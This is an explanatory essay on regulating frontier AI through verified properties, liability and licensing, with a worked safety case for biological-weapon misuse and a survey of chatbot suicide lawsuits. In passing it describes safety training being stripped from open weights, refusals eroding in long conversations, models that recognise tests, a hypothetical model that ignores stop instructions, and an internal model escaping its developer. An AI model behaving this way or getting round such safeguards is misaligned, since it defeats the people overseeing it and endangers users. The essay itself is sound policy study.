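# Regulating AI on the Basis of Verified System Properties, Compared with Liability and Licensing

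## Three ways to control harm from AI

Governments have three main legal ways to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Assurance requires evidence that a system has certain properties, such as an error rate below some limit. Liability makes those responsible for harm pay for it. Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a powerful model, until a public authority permits it. All three are older than AI, and a new car or medicine is typically subject to some mixture of them.

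Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) calls the rules these companies must follow before releasing a model "anemic". For now, the companies are held accountable mostly through tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation.

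A developer about to release a frontier model might say that the model will not give substantial help in making a biological weapon. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including ways a model might make weapons easier to develop. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who favours liability, uses an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon as an example of a risk that developers create but do not bear.

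### What each instrument asks of the developer

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can examine, that a system has a stated property under stated conditions. To meet an assurance requirement, the developer would have to make its claim specific enough for an outsider to check, by stating who might be helped, with which tools, over how long a conversation, and whether "substantial" help is measured against what a library already offers. These details set the operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings that the claim covers. The developer then supplies evidence, often with a structured argument (an assurance case) that links it to the claim, and a verifier, meaning a person or body other than the developer, checks it. This work comes before anyone is hurt, and the burden of proof is on the developer. If the verifier wrongly passes the model,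 the public carries the risk, and victims bear the loss unless some other rule shifts it. The developer loses time and money if the model is wrongly failed, and customers may have to wait for a safe product.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, which courts enforce after the harm has happened. Developers don't have to file anything when they release a system, but the prospect of a lawsuit pressures them to take care. The two basic forms are strict liability, under which an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The economist Steven Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* why either rule can produce the right amount of care. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm if one occurs. The best level of care, *x\**,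 minimizes the total cost to society, *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable injurer bears this whole cost, so it chooses *x\**. Under negligence, if the court sets the required care at *x\**, the injurer also minimizes its own cost by spending *x\**, because it then avoids liability.

Strict liability requires a court to establish the harm and its cause, while negligence also requires it to decide how much care was due and how much the defendant took. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, so the victims of a biological attack would have to prove that the model's help contributed to it and that the developer had been careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts could lighten this burden when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by urging a user towards suicide, by letting a jury infer negligence from the malfunction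 alone. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. It is less clear whether good laboratory advice to the wrong person would count as a malfunction, since the same answer might help someone who works on vaccines.

Mistakes under liability can hurt both victims and developers. Victims who have a good case but cannot prove it go without compensation. Developers who fear that a court will misjudge their precautions may, as Shavell notes, spend too much on them.

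Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it, and the authority can refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. The developer in the example would apply before release, or under some proposals before training, and would have to persuade the authority that the model was safe enough, so doubt would count against the applicant. Under a bare assurance requirement, a developer that has supplied adequate evidence may go ahead without anyone's consent. An authority that wrongly refuses a license keeps the developer out of its market and denies the public the model's benefits, while one that wrongly grants a license exposes the public to danger and may falsely reassure them. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the diesel emissions scandal as evidence that permit procedures are hard to apply and easy to get round.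 They also criticize liability, because a company can weigh a small, uncertain risk of being sued against large profits now, and can limit what it eventually pays through settlement or bankruptcy.

### Four kinds of property

A property is something that can be true or false of a system. The developer might mean any of four different properties by "will not give substantial help."

It might mean that the model lacks the ability. If true, this claim about capability is the most reassuring of the four, because no prompt can extract knowledge that the model does not have. It is also hard to establish, because a little further training (fine-tuning), or added software that lets the model use tools and plan, can improve its performance a good deal. Ramakrishnan points out that people may discover the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities only after its release.

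If the model does have the ability, its developer may mean instead that it tends to refuse. Developers measure such tendencies by counting how often a model misbehaves across many test conversations, and they reduce that rate with further training. The improvement can be fragile. Long conversations can make a model less likely to refuse, and researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta had published.

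Developers can also put safeguards around the model, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and the power to suspend accounts. A claim about how well these safeguards resist someone trying to get past them means little until the developer specifies how skilled and persistent that person is.

The last kind of property concerns how the developer works: whether it tests models before release, protects the weights from theft, keeps records and investigates incidents. An inspector can check much of this from documents and interviews. These practices support the developer's claim only indirectly, because a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. But checking them covers dangers that a test of the released product would miss. Ramakrishnan stresses the theft of weights and the models that companies use only internally, one of which has already escaped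 from a frontier company and caused trouble outside it.

The instruments depend on these properties in different ways. Negligence law depends largely on how the developer worked, though the other three properties help to show which precautions were reasonable. Strict liability requires none of them, only harm and its cause. An assurance requirement or a licence can demand any of the four, and the legislature's choice among them matters a great deal.

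### The model, the product and the product in use

A property can belong to a model, to a product built on it, or to the use of that product in a particular setting. Developers train the model, and they or their customers add filters, tools and an interface to make the product. A claim that holds at one level can fail at the next.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates the gap between model and product. It launched with safeguards that have a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics. Testing that service would show what customers receive, but much less about what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards. The gap can widen when others modify the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that fine-tunes a copy of a developer's weights to diagnose rare diseases. Because the developer tested a different system, its tests offer patients little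 protection if the university does its work carelessly.

Whether safeguards can support the biological-weapons claim may depend on how the developer releases the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and cut users off, so it has some basis for a claim about safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, users can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist such tampering, so far without success. For a model with published weights, the only dependable basis for the claim is therefore that the model lacks the capability.

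People disagree about whether the law should apply to AI applications, the models they are built on, or both. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued for liability for specific applications but not for base models. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to completely exempt developers whose models enable misuse. The European Union's AI Act has rules for high-risk applications and separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends that split, arguing that a frontier model's capabilities can be a threat whatever use its developer intended.

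### Shavell's four factors

The economics paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, working paper 1983; *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984) compares liability with safety regulation, which includes both licences and compulsory assurance. The choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

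Liability has an advantage when the injurer knows more about the risk than the regulator does. A firm that expects to pay for harm will use everything it knows about its own product, while a regulator that knows less may demand the wrong precautions. In the example, the developer knows the model best. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers also learn things earlier than regulators, and that some of what they know is hard to pass on even under a duty to share it. But governments probably know more about pathogens and about who is trying to get them. Ramakrishnan adds that fear of lawsuits gives a developer a reason not to investigate its model's dangers or disclose them. This argument for liability is weaker if the party best placed to learn about a risk prefers not to.

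Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Liability then deters the firm less, because it can lose no more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this problem from environmental law. A successful biological attack could cause damage beyond the assets of even the richest developer, which favours rules that apply before release. Insurance can help, but it has to be compulsory, since a firm has little reason to insure against damages it will never pay.

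An injurer may also escape liability because nobody traces the harm to it or because victims do not sue. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a model, or might find that the attacker had consulted several, none of which a court could call the probable cause. *Catastrophic Liability* warns that courts will be unable to settle such questions without thorough records of how developers built their systems. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US government report, observes that even in everyday cases people may not realise that an AI system harmed them. The standard remedy is to increase damages. If courts hold a fraction *q* of injurers liable, damages of *h/q* restore the incentive, so a developer with a one-in-four chance of being held liable should owe four times the harm. This remedy is nearly useless for a biological attack,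 because a developer that cannot pay for the harm once cannot pay for it four times over.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must examine safe and dangerous systems alike. Court cases are still expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that liability costs a dollar or more to administer for every dollar that reaches a victim. In the example, a regulator would have to review every frontier release to prevent an attack that may never come. But only a few companies make such releases, and reviewing them costs little compared with the harm an attack could cause.

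The case for acting before release looks strong for this danger, mainly because of the middle two factors. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for government approval of frontier models, gives the same weight to harms that would bankrupt a developer. The answer would be different for a delivery robot that breaks a pedestrian's ankle, because the victim knows whom to sue and the company can pay. Shavell reached a similar conclusion in 1984, favoring liability for the typical tort and direct constraints for serious hazards to health or the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), showed that using both is generally better, because neither alone brings risk down to the right level. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability falls short because injurers can escape suit or run out of money.

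### How evidence acquires legal force

Unlike a court judgment, which binds the parties, or a licence condition, which binds its holder, evidence binds nobody by itself. Even if the developer commissioned excellent tests of its claim about biological weapons and a verifier confirmed every one, the result would have no legal consequence until a rule gave it one. Even an official standard may achieve little if there is no penalty for ignoring it. England's National Health Service has safety standards for digital health technology, yet *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026) cites research in which only 25.6% of the digital products in use in NHS organisations were fully assured. One of the levers Cockburn lists is a rule of proof that lets a regulator presume against the supplier when evidence is missing.

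A licensing authority could refuse a permit unless a verifier had confirmed the developer's claim. It could also base its decision on that finding instead of conducting its own full investigation, a practice known as regulatory reliance. Verification could also matter in a lawsuit. American courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. A legislature could go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a developer from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. NTIA, however, held that assurance evidence does not replace liability rules, and quoted one group's warning that companies might commission audits to evade liability.

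Assurance can also be a separate requirement that involves no permit and doesn't depend on a victim bringing a case. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. These duties concern how a developer works, the last of the four kinds of property. A developer that had no framework, or failed to report an incident as required, would break such a law even if its model had never helped anyone make a weapon.

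## The case for relying on demonstrated properties

The laws in California and New York deal with how developers work. Supporters of assurance also want developers to show, before release, that the system itself has the properties that other people's safety depends on.

Supporters first point out that the developer has the model, the training records and the people who built it, while regulators and victims have far less. NTIA concluded in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that companies that release AI systems should be responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed. It quoted three advocacy groups that object to leaving this work to "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users". Shavell counted a firm's superior knowledge in favour of liability. An assurance requirement addresses the same gap in knowledge by making the firm turn what it knows into evidence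 that others can examine.

Verification also provides evidence before any harm occurs, which matters most when nobody could pay for the harm afterwards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long careers in assuring critical software to describe how this works in civil aviation. Engineers building a flight-control system describe the environment it will operate in, identify hazards, write safety requirements to address each one, and verify that the finished system meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because this verification failed. The accidents came from wrong or incomplete requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not address the failure of a single sensor. Verification can therefore work extremely well, but it is of little use when the requirements are wrong.

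Supporters also like assurance because a rule can state the required result and leave the method open. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why that matters for machine learning. Standards for industrial machinery sort safety functions into levels by the risk if they fail, and tables list the measures engineers should apply at each level. The tables are designed for software that people wrote line by line, so they offer little guidance on neural networks. Carrying over the numerical targets would not help either. The most demanding level allows a failure between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 uses, while typical machine-learning classifiers are wrong between once in ten and once in a thousand. Adler and Klaes propose that the manufacturer argue, case by case, that the measures it chose are sufficient.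 British regulators have worked this way since 1965, starting with the nuclear industry. The drawback is that an official has to judge an argument, which takes more skill than ticking off a list.

### Malta's voluntary scheme

Malta put a version of this approach into law. Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as the first national assurance framework for AI implemented by a legally empowered authority. Ellul chaired that authority, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, so this is the regulator's own account.

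Certification is voluntary unless another authority requires it for an activity it oversees. Malta's financial regulator required audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and its health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. Ellul and colleagues think the law should apply to the activity rather than the technology, since a discriminatory insurance decision is just as objectionable when a clerk makes it.

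An applicant writes a "blueprint" that explains what the system does, how it works, where its limits lie and how the operator manages its risks. An independent auditor approved by the authority compares the system's code and operation with the blueprint, and the authority then decides whether to issue a certificate. The applicant must also build in safeguards that operate while the system is in use. A "harness" watches inputs and outputs and deals with any that fall outside declared bounds. A separate "forensic node" records them for later investigation. A technical administrator must be able to halt the system and restore an earlier version if the authority or a court requires it. The certificate needs a new audit after every material change and at each renewal, which is every two years.

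If the certified system behaves differently from its plain-English description, the description prevails in law. This turns a technical claim into a legal commitment, which few other schemes attempt. But comparing code with a blueprint shows little about what a model has learned, as Ellul and colleagues acknowledge, and the harness works only if someone can define unacceptable outputs in advance. That is feasible for a trading system with a spending limit but much harder for a chatbot that answers questions about virology. Ellul and colleagues designed the scheme for narrow systems and left more general AI for later.

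### What experts could check in 2023

Governments want many things from AI besides code that matches its description. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined two public purchasing checklists, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, to find out which requirements experts could check. They assumed that enough qualified people were available and considered only whether the methods existed.

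Experts already had methods for checking some requirements. They could judge the quality of data labels by how often annotators agreed, measure whether a dataset under-represented a group if the data recorded who belonged to it, and raise an alarm when a system's outputs crossed a set threshold. Other requirements needed new methods. Experts lacked a good way to tell whether traffic images from one city would work for driverless cars in another, or to certify that a drug-discovery model would stay within its permitted uses and not design biochemical weapons. A few requirements only looked technical. For example, Canada's directive entitles people to a "meaningful explanation" of a decision, but what counts as meaningful differs between a refused loan and a medical error.

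Methods have improved since 2023, but the pattern in these findings still holds. Experts could check a requirement once someone had chosen what to measure and what limit to set. If a legislature requires only that a system be "safe" or "fair", whoever checks the system has to make those choices.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case makes such choices visible. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its three parts: claims about the system or its surroundings; evidence from observations, measurements and experiments; and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims, step by step, up to one top claim.

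Suppose a company wants to show that its delivery robot will not injure pedestrians. The company breaks this claim into smaller ones: the robot detects anyone within five metres, it can stop within two, and a bumper cuts the motor if detection fails. It then has to explain why these smaller claims, if true, would establish the original one, and in doing so it may notice that it has forgotten about people who step out from behind a parked van. It keeps dividing the claims until evidence can settle each one, such as a claim about stopping distance on wet pavement. Finally, it records every doubt anyone has raised, which engineers call a defeater, and either answers it or openly accepts the remaining risk.

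Bloomfield and Rushby set a high standard for the argument. The smaller claims should together entail the larger one, and nobody should be able to think of new information that would change the verdict. They also prefer reasons based on design to those based on statistics. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core contains too little fissile material, and this reason is more convincing than any calculation that an explosion is improbable.

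Researchers began to adapt the method to frontier models around 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments into four families, using the analogy of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a reliable security firm vouches for its safety (deference, where the firm stands for a trusted AI adviser). They expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view of the early stages. It held that capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks from models of that time, such as an irreversible loss of human control.

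### What a regulator needs before relying on the evidence

A well-organised safety case can still be a poor basis for a legal decision, so a regulator should be satisfied on several points before relying on one, starting with the claim itself. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI safety components that need outside assessment under EU product rules, calls for claims precise enough to turn a safety requirement into a measurable property of the model. Making a claim precise often means claiming less. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) observes that a developer would struggle to support a claim that a system poses no cyber risk. The developer could defend with more confidence a claim that damage above a given sum has at most a given probability.

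The law also has to set the acceptable level of risk, because engineering cannot. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits, and they note that people tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from aircraft. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues gave the illustrative example of a safety case that puts the probability of catastrophe during a deployment below 0.1%, with lower limits for worse catastrophes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk as a subject for research. Aircraft software has standards that fix how much rigour a given risk demands, but frontier AI has none, as Barrett and colleagues point out. Developers therefore decide for themselves how much assurance is enough, and a regulator that accepts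 their evidence also accepts that decision.

The evidence must then support the specific claim being made. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the measured claim, which a test directly supports, from the useful claim that people want to draw from it. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) mentions that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model. This measured claim would support a useful one only with an account of which requests Meta used, how hard the testers tried, and whether the remaining 2% included anything that mattered. An attacker can also ask repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

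Evidence about a system can be good and still not cover the conditions in which the system will be used. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. Its reliability depends on workers' body heat showing through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear. For a chatbot, the relevant conditions include the languages people use, the tools they connect and the length of their conversations.

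A regulator also needs to know how confident the assessors are in their estimate of a system's safety, which is different from how safe they think it is. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who has been right on nineteen days out of twenty, which gives 95% confidence in a forecast of sunshine. Similarly, assessors might be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses.

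People who build a case tend to notice what supports it, so someone else should look for reasons it might be false. Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. They cite the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, where the investigator recommended replacing safety cases with risk cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This dispute is largely about form, and Barrett and colleagues, using a different method, also want outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

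A verifier must also check the work and be independent enough that its agreement counts as evidence. It should confirm that the tested system is the one people will use, which requires exact records of the model version, filters and settings.

Last, the finding has to expire. Clymer and colleagues would limit each approval in 2024-style safety cases to a fixed "deployment window" and revoke it at once if new evidence undermined the argument. Locherer and colleagues add indicators for monitoring individual claims during use. For example, a system that detects people might trigger a review after missing the same person in five successive camera frames. Malta's two-year interval would be far too long for a frontier model, because users may find a new way around its safeguards within days of release.

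### A case for the biological-weapon claim

The developer in the earlier example said that its model would not give substantial help in making a biological weapon. The easiest way to support this claim would be to argue that the model is incapable of giving such help. Clymer and colleagues described in 2024 how this could work. Specialists write harmless questions that stand in for the dangerous task, and the developer shows that the model fails them even after training on similar ones. But this argument is becoming harder to make as models improve. *AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report* now compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in bacteriology and virology. By 2025, OpenAI had announced that its models were about to reach its threshold for high risk, and Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards for its newest model.

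The developer will therefore probably have to argue that its safeguards are good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include several people who work at AISI, sets out a general argument of this kind. Applied to biology, the top claim might read, "For the next twelve months, public access to this model through the developer's own service will raise expected deaths from biological attacks by no more than *T* a year." The law would set *T*. The table gives a simplified version of the rest of the argument.

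| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The service adds to the risk only by helping novices | Specialists' study of possible attacks; tests with trained biologists | It also helps experts, or someone steals the weights |
| 2. The test requests represent what a novice would ask | Request set written by biosecurity specialists | Attackers split the task into innocent-looking questions |
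| 3. The testers evade safeguards at least as well as novices | Records of their skill, time and pay | Users share a method that the testers missed |
| 4. The public gets safeguards at least as strong as those tested | Version records checked by the verifier | An update weakens a filter |
| 5. The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Comparison of test and live behaviour | The model recognises tests |
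| 6. The effort needed to evade the safeguards keeps added deaths below *T* | A calculation from test results and expert estimates | The estimates are wrong |
| 7. The developer will keep the safeguards working and repair them before the risk passes *T* | Repair records, rehearsals, rewards for reported flaws | Repairs take longer than the month allowed |

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A red team of testers tries to get the guarded model to answer harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each tester fulfils over time. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model would give. Suspending testers' accounts would disrupt the experiment, so the developer lets them continue and adds the time a real user would lose to a ban. The developer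 can then estimate how much work the safeguards impose on an attacker.

The developer then has to turn hours into deaths. Clymer and colleagues do this with an "uplift model", which combines the time an attack takes with the time that attackers are willing to spend. Much simplified, the added harm is

*U = N × H × (s₁ − s₀)*

where *N* is the number of serious attempts a year, *H* is the number of deaths if one succeeds, *s₀* is the average chance of success without the model, and *s₁* is the chance with the guarded model. The red team's results affect *s₁*, because an attacker who must spend weeks getting past filters is more likely to give up. Take some invented numbers: ten attempts a year, 10,000 deaths from a success, and a chance of success that rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The model then adds 100 expected deaths a year. If the law set *T* at 150, the developer would pass.

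### Where the case is weakest

Claim 6 is the weakest step. In the invented example, doubling the number of attempts to twenty would raise the added deaths to 200, and the developer would fail. Yet red-teaming cannot reveal how many people will try to make a biological weapon next year. Estimates of that number and of the attackers' patience come from surveys of experts, who have very few real attacks to learn from. The Singapore Consensus prioritizes uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much a model improves people's performance. These studies can narrow the uncertainty about *s₁ − s₀*, but they cannot determine *N*. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a general gap in AI evaluation, which lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful".

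Even if claim 6 were sound, the case would need all seven claims to hold. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Barrett and colleagues worked backwards from 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, and found that it required 99.3% confidence in every part. Adding up the doubts, which does not require the claims to be independent, gave them nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. They doubt that anyone could be that confident about future events. Each argument needs less confidence when a developer has two separate arguments for the same conclusion, because both would have to fail.

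Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think that cases like this start too late. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, rather than because test planes didn't crash. A case that a developer assembles just before release mostly shows that testers didn't find a problem they couldn't fix, and it can easily become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. For biological weapons, they would begin with the training data, then cover the training that teaches a model to refuse, the safeguards at release and the monitoring afterwards, and have a named person accept the remaining risk. This would improve the example, because a developer that had removed dangerous material from the training data would have a partly separate reason to believe the top claim. But the comparison with aircraft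 is limited, because engineers understand how a wing design affects flight much better than they understand how a training decision affects a model's answers.

Bloomfield and Rushby draw a more radical lesson from that ignorance, which is to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can assure by conventional means. They consider it infeasible at present to show that a machine-learning system contains few faults, and they say that red-teaming and similar tests deliver "very low confidence". A guard works well when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A speed limiter on a robot meets this test easily, but a filter that must recognise dangerous biology has to understand a good deal of biology, so it is usually another learned model with its own weaknesses. Consistent with this, CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving'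 as systems advance* reports that AISI found safeguards were getting better but every system it tested remained open to some form of bypass. The developer in the example can reasonably claim to slow novices down but has no good basis for claiming to stop them.

### Is safety a property of a model?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to certifying models as safe. They argued that safety is not a property of a model, because harm depends on context that the model usually lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will use it for marketing or fraud. Similarly, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might phrase many biology questions identically. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a safety certificate for a model is misleading however good the tests behind it, and defences belong mainly outside the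 model, such as in email filters or the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Safety engineers largely agree with the premise. Bloomfield and Rushby say it makes sense to discuss a mechanism's safety only together with its surroundings, because that is where the hazards are. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. But they conclude that regulators should ask for claims about a system in use. The top claim in the worked case has this form, since it covers a specified service, group of users, period and kind of harm. DNA screening could be included in the argument as one reason attempts tend to fail.

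Component suppliers can still contribute to such a claim. Adler and Klaes recommend a modular approach, in which a supplier guarantees a property of its component under stated assumptions, and the manufacturer of the finished product must show that those assumptions hold. A model developer could likewise guarantee a refusal rate for users who reach the model through the developer's own service, and leave a hospital or a bank to argue that its product is safe for patients or customers.

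The objection still applies where nobody can describe the system as it will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this is a serious difficulty for general-purpose models, whose eventual applications are unknown, and suggest that assessors examine a range of representative applications. The problem is harder when a model's weights are published, because the developer can then claim only that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If that claim remains true after further training and with better tools, it does not depend on who is using the model or why.

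## The case for liability

An assurance requirement works only if somebody can state in advance which property a system should have. Liability doesn't need that, because the developer knows it will pay for the harm its system does and has to work out for itself how to prevent it.

Supporters of liability think the developer is the right party to choose precautions because of what it knows. Suppose an engineer notices that a new model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop when it has nearly finished a long task. No rule mentions this behaviour and no verifier has asked about it. A developer that expects to pay for any harm the model later causes has a reason to investigate, delay the release, or sell first to customers with low-stakes work. A regulator couldn't order any of these steps because it wouldn't know about the problem.

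The same pressure affects choices that safety rules seldom cover, such as how fast to add users or whether to give a half-tested model access to the company's own servers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. Weil was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation.

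### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Some forms of liability make more use of the developer's knowledge than others. In a negligence case, the claimant usually has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. That is hard in a young field, where the only people who know what was possible may work for the defendant. A developer that takes reasonable care also isn't liable in negligence for the harm that remains, even though that harm may double if the developer doubles its number of users. Shavell's result that negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care therefore doesn't extend to how much of an activity a firm carries on.

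Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: a manufacturing fault in one item, an unsafe design, and a missing warning. Every user of a chatbot gets much the same model, so most claims concern design or warnings. Although lawyers call this liability strict, a design claim often depends on whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. The rules cover only products, so someone harmed by a service generally has to prove negligence.

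In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil favours the strictest form of liability and compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law applies strict liability to such activities, which it calls abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people take care. The comparison is open to challenge because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, though only a handful of companies train frontier models. A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models as an "ultra-hazardous activity".

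Strict liability also weakens Ramakrishnan's objection that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models. Under negligence, a developer can lose a case because an internal memo shows it knew of a danger. A developer under strict liability pays whether or not it knew, so it gains more by finding the danger early. The memo could still help a claimant prove what caused the harm, so developers would still have some reason not to investigate.

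### The chatbot cases

American courts are now working out which of these forms applies to chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* lists the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which included negligence and strict product liability for both design and warnings.

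On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits. Conway's order is therefore one trial judge's ruling on a preliminary motion, which other judges may follow or ignore.

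The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is ongoing. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint argued that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the family can use OpenAI's existing practice as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

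A California court has since coordinated Raine with similar cases. There were twelve when the court ordered this in February, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict product liability does not apply. The families reply that OpenAI made deliberate design decisions, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, and that these are defects like any other. The plaintiffs in the newest suit fault ChatGPT for failing to end a conversation with a suicidal 15-year-old or alert the emergency services.

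OpenAI has also failed to stop a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as The Answer San Diego reports in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Surviving a motion doesn't establish liability, however. Bexis (2025), a blogger on drug and device law, pointed out in December that no court had yet found a chatbot company liable, and the Garcia settlement a month later removed the leading candidate for such a ruling. Developers know that they can be sued and may pay to settle, but they can't yet tell which precautions would protect them.

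### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would settle the product question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists the claims it would allow as defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability. Bexis objects that the bill's findings treat allegations from the pending chatbot cases as if courts had already accepted them. The Trump America AI Act, a Republican discussion draft of March 2026, would put a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

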